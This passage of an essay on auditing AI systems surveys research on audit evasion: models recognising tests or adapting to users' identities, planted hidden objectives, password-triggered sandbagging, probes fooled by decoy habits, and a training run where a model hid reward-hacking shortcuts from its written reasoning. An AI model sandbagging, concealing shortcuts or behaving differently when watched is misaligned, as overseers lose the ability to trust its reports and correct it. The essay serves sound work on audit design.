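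The auditor must also decide what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries, as in the table above, and compares three definitions of failure. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, a broader one adds cases where the model did not refuse, and the broadest also adds gibberish. OpenAI's GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.10% of the time. Google's Gemma produced almost none but had a non-refusal rate of 14.14%. A developer could therefore improve its result considerably by choosing the most favorable definition.

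### When a company can change its answers

Even a good sample describes only the system that answered the auditor, which may not be the one the public uses. In 2015, US regulators accused Volkswagen of equipping diesel cars with software that detected the standard laboratory emissions test. The cars ran their full pollution controls during the test, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. This kind of cheating is easier with an online service, because the company runs the software on its own servers and can often tell who is asking.

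*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) formalizes the problem mathematically. An auditor sends inputs to a lender's model and measures the gap between two groups' approval rates. The lender answers honestly, but afterwards it may switch to any other model that gives the same answers on those inputs. An audit is *manipulation-proof* if the measured gap is close to the replacement's true gap, whichever replacement the lender picks.

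Random sampling can fail this test. Suppose group A has 200 possible applicants and the auditor samples 100 of them. The auditor's estimate may be accurate at the time of the audit. But if the lender's model is flexible enough, the lender can later change its decisions on the other 100 and move the group's approval rate by up to 50 percentage points.

Yan and Zhang looked for ways to use knowledge of the type of model to choose more informative inputs. This can work for simple models. If a lender has to use a weighted sum of a few facts about each applicant, an auditor can learn the weights fairly precisely from a modest number of well-chosen applicants, and the lender has little left to change.

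For models that can fit any data, Godinot and colleagues proved that no way of choosing inputs beats random sampling. They measured how far apart the gaps of two models can be when both agree with every answer the auditor received:

**Range = 2 − (share of group A tested + share of group B tested)**

The gap can be anywhere from −1, where the lender approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other, to +1, where it does the reverse, so a range of 2 means the audit rules nothing out. If the auditor tests 10% of each group, the range is still 1.8, because the lender can treat the remaining 90% however it likes. To narrow the range to 0.1, the auditor would have to test 95% of each group.

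Godinot and colleagues also tried four types of model on three datasets, testing 10% of the data each time. On the two larger datasets, simple models, such as linear ones, left little room for manipulation. More flexible models left more room, and on two of the three datasets the range came close to its maximum of 2.

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) proved in *Fairness Auditing* that, after an audit of a fixed size, a company can widen the gap by at least (*N* − *B*)/*s*. Here *N* is the number of decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap, *B* is the number of cases the auditor may test, and *s* is the size of the larger group.

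Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, and the lender approves 600 from group A and 500 from group B. To widen the gap, it could approve the 400 it rejected from A and reject the 500 it approved from B, so *N* is 900. With 300 tests, the bound is (900 − 300)/1,000 = 0.60. The lender can raise the gap from 10 percentage points to 70 without changing any answer the auditor saw.

That figure assumes that the auditor spent every test on a decision the lender wanted to reverse. If the auditor instead has to test equal numbers from each group and measure the original gap to within five points, the possible increase is at least 73 points. So a representative sample, which gives a better estimate of fairness today, can give weaker protection against changes tomorrow. (The choice of cases matters here because the bound counts only changes that widen the gap. The range in the earlier theorem covers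 changes in both directions.)

These are worst cases. A lender that reversed most of its untested decisions would turn away good customers and make bad loans. In the experiments by Verma, Manisha and Gujar, simulated companies limited to ordinary types of model couldn't widen the gap as much as the bound for an unrestricted company allows. Larger audits reduced the room for manipulation further but didn't eliminate it.

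The results mean that a black-box audit can support a conclusion about the answers the auditor received during the test. It cannot guarantee that the service will remain fair. A standard could require the auditor to repeat the same inputs later without warning, but this would only show whether the company had changed those answers.

A company could also give false answers during the audit while its customers still get the real ones. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculated that in a test with 200 people from each group, two false answers hide one percentage point of unfairness and 20 hide ten points. If the smaller group has only 40 people in the test, four false answers are enough to hide ten points.

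The paper cites a case in which a company took advantage of knowing what regulators were looking for. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had tracked the keywords Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements in its public Ad Library. Meta then ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements that came up, so the regulators saw fewer scams.

Under the proposed remedy, the company first answers a large pool of questions and commits to its answers. The auditor then collects a random subset using *private information retrieval*, a cryptographic method that keeps the company from learning which answers the auditor took. The auditor also plants a few *canaries*, questions whose real answers it already knows, perhaps because it asked them as an ordinary customer. To be confident of passing, a company has to falsify answers throughout the pool, which makes it more likely to alter a canary.

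Suppose the pool has 2,000 questions, the auditor uses 400 of them, and there are five canaries, each with an 80% chance of going unnoticed. By the paper's formulas, the chance of catching a company that hides ten points rises from 18% to 48%. But the formula for the pool gives the number of false answers needed for a 95% chance of passing, and a company willing to take a bigger risk could use fewer. In the experiments, the method often roughly doubled the chance of detection. It worked much less well on a dataset where one group made up only 8% of cases, and there the auditor would probably miss the manipulation even with 50 canaries.

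Auditors also have to keep their reference data private. An auditor might compare a company's answers with a dataset of correct decisions and suspect manipulation if the two differ too much. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues proved in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) that a company that knows what the auditor considers plausible can always give answers that look both fair and honest, if any such answers exist. This secrecy is awkward for a standard, because publishing the test cases would let auditors repeat each other's work. One compromise is to publish the method for building a test set and let each auditor keep the cases secret, although two auditors may then get somewhat different results.

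### Models that respond to who is asking

A system can behave differently under test without anyone cheating. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when someone was testing it. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study of 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, in which the research programme MATS and the evaluation group Apollo Research found that leading models were surprisingly good at telling tests from real conversations.

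In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published a study with the nonprofit lab Transluce on whether models also adapt to the person they appear to be talking to. They ran Claude models in Claude Code, a programming tool that can include the user's email address in the text the model receives. They prepared 280 identities, split equally between well-known people in AI, invented colleagues at the same organisations, celebrities from other fields, and invented members of the public.

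The researchers gave the model the same 100 or so items in each of four tasks, changing only the identity. The model had to predict its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimate its chance of solving hard questions, grade answers, and respond to borderline harmful requests.

The effects were small on average. With well-known people in AI, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and 1.5 points less confident of solving hard questions, than with members of the public. Its grades were 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale, and it refused borderline requests about equally often.

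Some names had much larger effects. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the model's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5.0 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. For the linguist Emily Bender, suspicion rose by 14 points. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had sought this treatment, and they think it is almost certainly an accident of training.

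They then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. With her, 22 of the models reported lower confidence in their own behaviour, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. But the people with the largest effects vary between models, and in a full repeat of the study on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, Askell ranked 45th.

An auditor can't count on a model's written reasoning to reveal that the user's identity affected its behaviour. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user's identity in 30% of its reasoning traces, but the latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3%, even though their behaviour still changed.

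Auditors may affect the results even though most are less famous than Askell. Invented employees of AI organisations produced shifts in the same direction as the well-known people, but smaller. When the researchers described an invented user as someone who tests Claude for misaligned behaviour, the shifts were sometimes larger than those for famous names. An auditor who logs in with a work address may therefore see slightly different behaviour from what the public sees.

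It is unclear how much this matters for a real audit. Zhong and colleagues mostly measured short answers to fixed prompts, not performance on critical tasks. Several pilot tests showed no effect, and these tended to use more objective questions. Detailed marking schemes also closed the gap in grades in three cases out of four. People writing a standard could therefore reduce the problem by preferring tests with clear right answers, but many important safety questions have no clear right answer.

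### Sampling real use instead

Chiodo argues that auditors cannot trust test environments alone and need to sample the model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". They can do this by drawing random conversations from the company's logs, where the inputs come from real users. The 3/*n* formula then applies to the period they sampled.

Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that having people evaluate random interactions doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems.

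His objection is strongest for rare and severe failures. To have a 95% chance of finding a failure that occurs once in a million uses, reviewers would have to read three million conversations, and by then the failure may have hurt someone. An auditor who examines a model before its release has no logs to sample and must use artificial tests. For common failures in a system already in use, such as wrong advice about welfare benefits, Chiodo's approach should give better evidence than invented prompts.

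Sampling from logs also requires the company to hand over complete records, and a company that would falsify its answers might leave out the worst conversations. An auditor could check for missing records by holding conversations with the service through ordinary customer accounts and then looking for those conversations in the logs.

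## Whether seeing inside the model settles the question

An auditor who samples a company's logs or sends test questions to its system sees only the system's inputs and outputs. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more, and distinguished several further kinds of access. With grey-box access, the auditor sees some internal information, such as the probability of each word in an answer. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect and modify the whole model. Outside-the-box access covers resources beyond the model itself, such as its training data, the developer's own test results and help from the developer's staff.

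| Access to | What the auditor can find out |
|---|---|
| Output probabilities | How likely a particular answer is, even if it is too rare to turn up in a sample |
| Weights and internal computations | Which inputs are most likely to make the model fail, and whether it represents a certain kind of information |
| Further training of the model | Whether an ability that the developer suppressed comes back |
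| Training data | Where a fault came from, and whether the model has already seen the test questions |
| Internal documents | What the developer knew, and what it did about it |
| Staff | Why people made their decisions, and what the documents leave out |

Suppose a chatbot gives one exact harmful answer to a certain prompt once in 10,000 tries. An auditor with black-box access would have to repeat the prompt about 30,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing that answer. An auditor with output probabilities can calculate the answer's probability directly by multiplying together the probabilities of its words, but still has to think of the prompt.

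An auditor who has the model's weights can calculate *gradients*, which show how the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly, and use them to search for inputs that make the system fail. This is harder with text than with images, because a word can't change slightly. Even so, Casper and colleagues note that people developed several of the most effective attacks on closed models by working on open ones.

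White-box access can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. An auditor could train a simple classifier to guess whether a user is conservative or liberal using the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a conversation. If the classifier does no better than chance, the activations probably don't contain the user's politics, so the model can't adapt to them. However, a better classifier might still detect the user's politics.

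The case for further training, or *fine-tuning*, is that safety training can suppress an ability without removing it. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. An auditor who tests only the finished product may therefore miss an ability that somebody else could restore with little training.

Auditors' access to internal documents varies widely. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case near the low end, in which OpenAI told the evaluation group METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. At the high end, a developer would hand over full test reports and transcripts, so the auditor could check whether a model failed a dangerous task because it lacked the ability or because the developer tested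 it badly.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the word. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for models with significant jumps in capability, and white-box access when the decision to release a model depends on the result. The Illinois phrase "all materials reasonably necessary" needs a similar interpretation.

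*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a solid academic consensus that deeper access permits more scrutiny. It also describes a gap between the secure access arrangements that are possible and those that companies have put in place. Some of the agreement comes from the same people, since Casper also co-wrote the paper by Charnock and colleagues. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit, because an auditor who has only read about a system has no concrete evidence of how it behaves. That seems right. Its further claim that black-box results are guaranteed to match behaviour in practice is hard to accept, because companies can falsify answers and models can recognise tests.

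### Looking for a flaw that someone planted

Researchers can measure how much access helps by planting a flaw in a model and asking others to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit errors in *reward models* (the programs that score a model's answers during training) and not to admit this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

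Three teams with access to the weights and the training data found it. The team that failed could only query the model. Between them, the successful teams used searches of the training data, prompts designed to expose it, and *sparse autoencoders*, which break activations down into features that people can interpret.

This is the best-known evidence for deeper access, but it rests on one failure by one team. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. The training data also included documents about the errors the model exploited. If a flaw arises by accident, the training data may not describe it.

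People can't play the same game twice, because they already know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a repeat of the game with AI agents instead of human teams. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and it often failed because it stuck to an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were key to winning, which is consistent with the result from the human teams.

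A larger test gave a different result. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests, in a total of 56 models. They varied how they taught each behaviour and how they trained the model to conceal it. An AI agent then investigated each model with different tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

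With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which was black-box, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. The white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easier models, but slightly lowered it on models with stronger training in concealment. One tool altered the model's activations to make it more honest. The model then often admitted to faults it didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%.

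So access to the weights doesn't guarantee a better audit, though the agent was a fairly small model and a human expert might have gotten more out of the same tools. The best black-box tools also need more control over the input than a chat window provides, so a standard that grants only "black-box access" could exclude them.

These success rates also affect how much a clean report should reduce suspicion of a flaw. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden flaw. If the method finds such flaws 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to 4.5%. On the models hardest to audit, the average success rate was 22.2%, and a clean result would lower the chance only to 8%. A standard could require auditors to report how often their method finds planted flaws, so that readers can make this calculation.

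False alarms are a problem too. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave five models to a team of three or four auditors. Two were *sandbagging*, or doing worse on certain tests than they could, and three were harmless. In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours, about a week's work for four people, and could read the models' activations but not train the models. They caught one sandbagger, missed the other, and accused all three harmless models.

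The opposing team had prepared for the audit by training the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model's answers, which made their poor results look natural. It had also given models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that set off the *probes*, simple classifiers that check activations for signs of deception. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger, but the auditors couldn't tell which readings to trust.

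In a second phase, the auditors could train the models and had another 80 person-hours. They got two out of five right, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

However, the second phase also produced the most useful result. After training on a single correct answer to a test question, both sandbaggers performed at their full ability. Harmless models sometimes improved too, so the training didn't reliably identify the sandbaggers. But an auditor who wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to know whether it was holding back. A standard could require the auditor to train the model briefly on each test and report the score afterwards. Taylor and colleagues warn that the method may work less well on models that sandbag for reasons of their own, because theirs had learned to underperform unless the prompt contained a password.

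Audits do better when the model isn't hiding anything. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an AI agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and cleared two harmless ones. Anthropic had not trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing.

### Why "explainable" is hard to audit

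People who write rules for AI often require systems to be explainable. Verma and colleagues describe explainability as a key principle behind the EU's AI Act, but note that the Act gives no specific rules or techniques for achieving it in an audit. An auditor would therefore have to choose an explanation method, and different methods can explain the same decision differently.

This can happen even when the auditor knows exactly how the system works. Suppose a lender rejects anyone who recently missed a payment, and anyone who has both a short credit history and no savings. The lender rejects an applicant who has all three problems. The table shows how much of the rejection three methods would attribute to each problem.

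| Method | Missed payment | Short history | No savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one problem at a time from her application | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add one problem at a time to a perfect application | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over every order of adding the problems | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

According to the first row, none of the problems mattered, because whichever one she fixed, the other two would still have been enough to get her application rejected. According to the second, only the missed payment mattered. The third row gives *Shapley values*, a method from game theory that is popular in machine learning. The three problems can be added in six possible orders. The missed payment changes the decision in four of them, and each of the other problems changes it in one.

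All three calculations are correct, and no accepted measure shows which is most faithful to the lender's rule. If a standard requires only that the lender be able to explain its decisions, one auditor could accept an explanation that another rejects, so the criterion fails the test of reliability. A lender could also pick the method that makes its decisions look best. The problem is worse with a large neural network, because there is no short rule to compare the explanations with.

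Casper and colleagues add that many black-box explanation methods fail to identify what caused a decision, and that a company can manipulate some of them to make a harmful decision appear harmless. White-box access allows better methods, but the lender's rule in this example was completely open and the methods still disagreed.

A narrower requirement would be easier to audit. A standard could require the lender to tell each rejected applicant which changes would have got her the loan. Here, the applicant would need a clean payment record plus either some savings or a longer credit history. The auditor can check the explanation by making those changes to her application and running it again. The applicant might still not learn why the lender has such a rule, but two auditors would agree on whether the explanation was true.

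Verma and colleagues also distinguish explainability from *auditability*, a system's capacity to be independently assessed. An auditor with good records and access to logs can establish what a system did and whether that met a criterion, even if nobody can explain how the model works internally.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like the explanation that auditors want. Charnock and colleagues note that this reasoning can help evaluators tell whether a model that failed a task was unable to do it or refused to. But the reasoning is also an output of the model, and training can change it like any other output.

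Google measured this effect by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. A shortcut is a way to score well without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work otherwise.

During the run, openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An auditor who relied on the reasoning would have missed the unmentioned shortcuts and reported a great improvement. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) adds that signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more common. If the total number of shortcuts grew by that much, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

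In a comparable run without the penalty, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty was probably the cause. The run was small and not part of any model Google released, and the exact figures may not carry over to other models. But the result gives auditors a good reason to ask whether training rewarded or penalized a model's reasoning before they rely on it. They would find this in the developer's training records, but probably not in the weights.

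An auditor also needs to know how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning. Cheng (2026) pointed out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on a test of this ability than any later model. But the test didn't exist when Google released the model, so anyone auditing it then would not have had this warning. UK AISI finds that current ways of overseeing models, including reading their reasoning, largely work well, but warns that future models may not reason in text.

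A standard could treat a model's written reasoning like an interview with an employee. If the reasoning mentions cheating, the auditor has a strong lead. If it doesn't, the auditor should still compare it with what the model did.

### What access costs

Developers have real reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can work out parts of a model's architecture from its output probabilities alone. An auditor who tests a version without safety training has a tool that could help with a cyberattack. Company staff also have to set up and supervise the access, which can take them away from other work.

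*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry group the Frontier Model Forum, describes practice at member developers and recommends outside assessment "where appropriate" and as a complement to internal work. It notes that rerunning a developer's tests in full takes a lot of time and computing power, and may be impossible where it would expose trade secrets. It also says that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, which is hard to dispute.

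*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors to have much more access, including to model internals, training processes, records of how companies made decisions, and staff. It ties the depth of access to the level of assurance the auditor is supposed to give. This seems the right principle for a standard, since an auditor who can't see the evidence shouldn't have to sign a confident conclusion. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, so they have an interest in the outcome too.

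Much of the conflict is about security, and other industries have dealt with similar problems. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear facilities in person. They also argue that a developer's employees may be a greater risk to its secrets than auditors, because competitors regularly try to hire them. For remote work, a developer can let auditors run analyses on its servers without letting them copy the weights. But some results reveal more than they appear to, and an auditor with enough of them could reconstruct part of the model. Casper and colleagues suggest a process for developers to object to particular requests and have someone else settle the dispute.

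Auditors, as well as developers, may want secrecy. If the developer sees the test questions, they could end up in the training data and spoil the test. In November 2026, Trask, Messing and colleagues reported in *Double Blind Evals* on a pilot with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Google put the model, and the outside evaluators put their questions, into a *secure enclave*, a computer whose hardware encrypts its memory so that even its operator can't read it. Each side could check what software was running before it sent anything. The evaluators got their results without seeing the model's weights or showing Google their questions.

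The encryption slows the computation by less than 5%, and Trask and colleagues found that the main obstacles were legal agreements and code reviews. The protection was incomplete because the evaluators couldn't inspect all of Google's code and depended on Google's own service to confirm what the enclave was running. The pilot only involved asking the model questions and scoring the answers, so it protected a black-box test and didn't show anyone how the model works.

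Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a different arrangement in September 2026. According to Krywko, he wants outside evaluators to work inside frontier companies, with about the same access as the companies' own risk teams and the right to publish what they find. Anthropic could remove confidential or security-sensitive material from their reports, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

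Chiodo objected that evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. He also thinks that a company which reserves the right to redact has already failed on safety. That goes too far, because some details would help an attacker. But Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial. A standard could partly address this by having someone other than the company decide what to remove, and by requiring the report to show where material was removed.

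Access is also of little use without enough time. Under the EU code, 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week, which is enough to run existing tests but usually not to design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. A longer audit can delay a release, and the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime, so the version the auditor examined may differ from the one people eventually use.

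## When the system changes after the audit

An audit conclusion rests on evidence about a particular system at a particular time. It expires when something the evidence depended on changes, such as the model's weights or the people who use the system. An expired conclusion may still be correct, and the changed system may even be safer, but nobody can tell from the old report.

Suppose a developer replaces its model every two months and an audit takes three. The auditor starts on January 1 with the version released that day. The developer replaces that version on March 1, so when the auditor signs the report on April 1, it describes a model that has been out of use for a month. If the auditor returns each January, the audits cover one version in six. By the end of the following March, the latest report describes a model the developer withdrew 13 months earlier.

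Having several teams audit all six versions wouldn't fix this, because each report would still arrive a month after its version was replaced. If audits took one month, readers would have a current report for half of each version's life. The developer could also hold each version back until its audit ends. It could still release a model every two months, but each would be at least three months old at release.

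Some audit conclusions stay valid longer than others. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year, but warn that other findings can become misleading within days or weeks. The annual audit in Illinois mostly concerns the developer's safety framework, so frequent releases undermine it less than they would an audit of a model's behaviour.

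### Four kinds of change

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a retailer that buys a program to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer could change the program in several ways.

| Kind of change | What the retailer does | Why the old evidence may not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications | Accuracy may shift between demographic groups |
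| New settings or instructions | Adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off | The same model now selects different people |
| New data or users | Uses the program for every job it advertises | Nobody tested it on applicants for those jobs |
| New tools | Adds a feature that assesses applicants' videos | Videos bring new ways to make mistakes |

Customers may not be told when a model is retrained. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that companies can change a hosted model's weights, safety policies and servers while customers keep reaching it under the same name. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT-5 responded to simulated users with delusions or conspiracy theories. When they repeated the test two months later under the same model name, they found a "complete reversal" in behaviour. A rule that requires a new audit when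 the version name changes would not have applied.

New settings and instructions can matter as much as new weights. Kirgis and colleagues also compared the ChatGPT website with the programming interface that most researchers use for tests. On the website, ChatGPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often. If both used the same underlying model, as the researchers assumed, the difference came from the layers around it, such as hidden instructions and filters.

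A system's performance can also change when nobody touches it. Suppose the retailer's program judges 95% of experienced applicants correctly but only 80% of school leavers. If 90% of applicants are experienced at the time of the audit, its overall accuracy is 93.5%. If that share later falls to 40%, accuracy drops to 86%, and a program that passed a 90% threshold at the audit would now fail. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) calls this *data drift* and distinguishes it from *concept drift*, where the right answer to the same input changes, as it would if the retailer's shops began to need different skills.

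Giving a system new tools can make its mistakes more harmful. A language model that drafts rejection letters for a retailer's manager to check is fairly harmless. If the retailer connects the same model to its email system, the model can send mistaken rejections before anyone notices the error.

### "Substantial modification" in the EU

The EU's AI Act has a rule for deciding which changes to a system matter. The rule will apply to high-risk systems in areas such as hiring from December 2027, and to those built into regulated products from August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

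Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. A later change is a *substantial modification* if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The modified system needs a new assessment. If the retailer makes such a change, the retailer becomes the provider and takes on a provider's duties.

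CERRE thinks the rule would probably apply if the retailer added video analysis and also began using the program to decide promotions. It is less sure that retraining the program, changing the cut-off or covering a wider range of jobs would be enough on its own. In June 2026 the European Commission was still writing guidelines on which changes trigger the rule.

The definition is partly circular. Finding out whether retraining has made the program biased requires measuring its bias again, which is a large part of what the new assessment would involve, so the provider will often have to guess whether it has. Under EU guidance on product rules, the provider doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect, which reduces the work somewhat.

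The provider also helps set the baseline. The more changes it plans for in the first assessment, the fewer will count as substantial later. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed these plans must be. A vendor might write "periodic retraining to maintain performance", which covers almost anything. Or it could promise to retrain only on the same kind of applications and to keep every group's selection rate above 85% of the highest group's. An auditor could check the second plan but not the first.

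A change to one system can also affect another. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one program to estimate the risk of surgery and a second to watch patients afterwards. The second program is slower to raise an alarm for patients the first rated as low risk. The first program's maker then recalibrates it on newer patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. But the second program's maker tested it with the old scores, so some alarms may now come too late. Because the recalibration was planned and nobody changed the second program, neither program is likely to count as substantially modified.

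The rule is hardest to apply to general-purpose chatbots. They usually have no initial conformity assessment for a particular purpose, so there is no baseline to compare a new version with.

### Getting changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed method for medical devices that use AI, called a *predetermined change control plan*. It is described in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the FDA reissued in August 2025. It works as follows:

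1. The maker lists the specific changes it intends to make and how often it expects to make them.
2. For each change, it writes a protocol covering the data, the retraining, the tests, the pass marks and how it will inform users.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.
4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device and authorises both.
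5. When the maker later makes a listed change, it follows the protocol. If the new version passes, the maker records the change, updates the label and releases the new version without another application.
6. If the change isn't on the list, or the maker can't follow the protocol, it will probably have to apply again.

One device with such a plan is Fibresolve, which analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The first version used only the scan, and the second also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 300 patients. Some of the researchers work for the device's maker.

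The plan had specified in advance that the second version could be no more than ten percentage points worse than the first at detecting the disease or at ruling it out. It was slightly better at both. It detected 44.6% of cases, up from 41.0%, and correctly ruled out the disease in 88.0% of patients without it, up from 86.6%. These figures imply that the new version corrected eight of the old one's mistakes and made two new ones.

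Ten points is a generous margin, about a quarter of the first version's detection rate. But the comparison was with the version the FDA had authorised. If each new version only had to come within ten points of the one before, three updates could lower the detection rate by almost 30 points without breaking the rule. The test also used patient records from 2005 to 2018, so it can't show whether the patients doctors see today are different.

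A plan cannot cover changes that take a device outside its intended use or that are too vague to test, and it can rarely cover new groups of patients or new conditions. The FDA gives the hypothetical example of software that sounds an alarm when a hospital patient becomes unstable. The maker retrains it, as planned, and finds that it can now predict instability before it starts. The maker needs a new authorisation to market the device for prediction, because the plan had no method for testing predictions.

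That example is awkward for anyone who wants to use these plans for general-purpose AI, because developers often discover what a new model can do only after they have trained it. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which discusses a plan to introduce the FDA's approach in the EU, notes that makers of innovative devices often can't anticipate the changes they will make. But strict rules can leave models out of date. The same paper reports that makers often stop updating their models once they are on the market because reassessment is expensive, even as patients and clinical practice change.

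Few makers used the plans at first. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 of 168 devices from 2024, or about 17%.

### Why the size of a change is a poor trigger

A standard could avoid much of this judgement by setting a numerical threshold, such as requiring a new audit whenever a developer alters more than 1% of a model's weights or uses more than a certain amount of computing power to retrain it. Any two auditors would agree on whether the developer had crossed the threshold, but a change below it could still have broad effects.

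Betley and colleagues trained a model only to write insecure computer code. It then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humanity. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) repeated this kind of training on Qwen2.5-32B in two ways. One updated all of the model's weights, while the other left them unchanged and trained a small add-on. Both used the same data, but only the model with the add-on became broadly misaligned. This was an exception, since updating all the weights usually causes the problem too. Still, if the number of altered weights had determined which model to re-audit, the auditor would have examined the wrong one.

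Measuring behaviour makes more sense. Researchers have done this since at least 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks.

*RADE* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much a system's safety decisions change between versions. The developer keeps a fixed set of requests and records whether each version answers each request, refuses it or passes it to a human. The drift between two versions is the share of requests where this outcome differs. If a medical chatbot treats 40 of 1,000 requests differently after an update, the drift is 4%. The auditor then knows which 40 requests to examine, though drift isn't a failure in itself.

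The measure does not capture whether answers are correct. If the chatbot answers a question about a drug both before and after the update, but now gives the wrong dose, the drift is zero. *RADE* therefore recommends also scoring the answers for correctness.

Language models' answers also vary without any update. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the same version gave different answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when they asked again. On tasks like theirs, a standard that required a new audit at 3% drift could trigger one when the model had not changed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, suggests first testing the unchanged model twice to measure how much of the apparent drift is noise.

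Kaplan then trained two small models on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. The training made them more likely to seek power or resources for themselves and to comply with harmful requests. A single score averaged over all the questions would have hidden these changes, because they were concentrated in a few areas.

One of the models could reason before answering. With reasoning switched on, it behaved almost exactly like a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training data was harmful. Its behaviour visibly changed only when the harmful share reached 90%. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the same model's behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. Companies often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a model could pass its re-audit and then behave worse after its settings change. Kaplan had deliberately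 altered these small models, and ordinary updates may have weaker effects. But requiring auditors to test a model both with and without reasoning would cost little.

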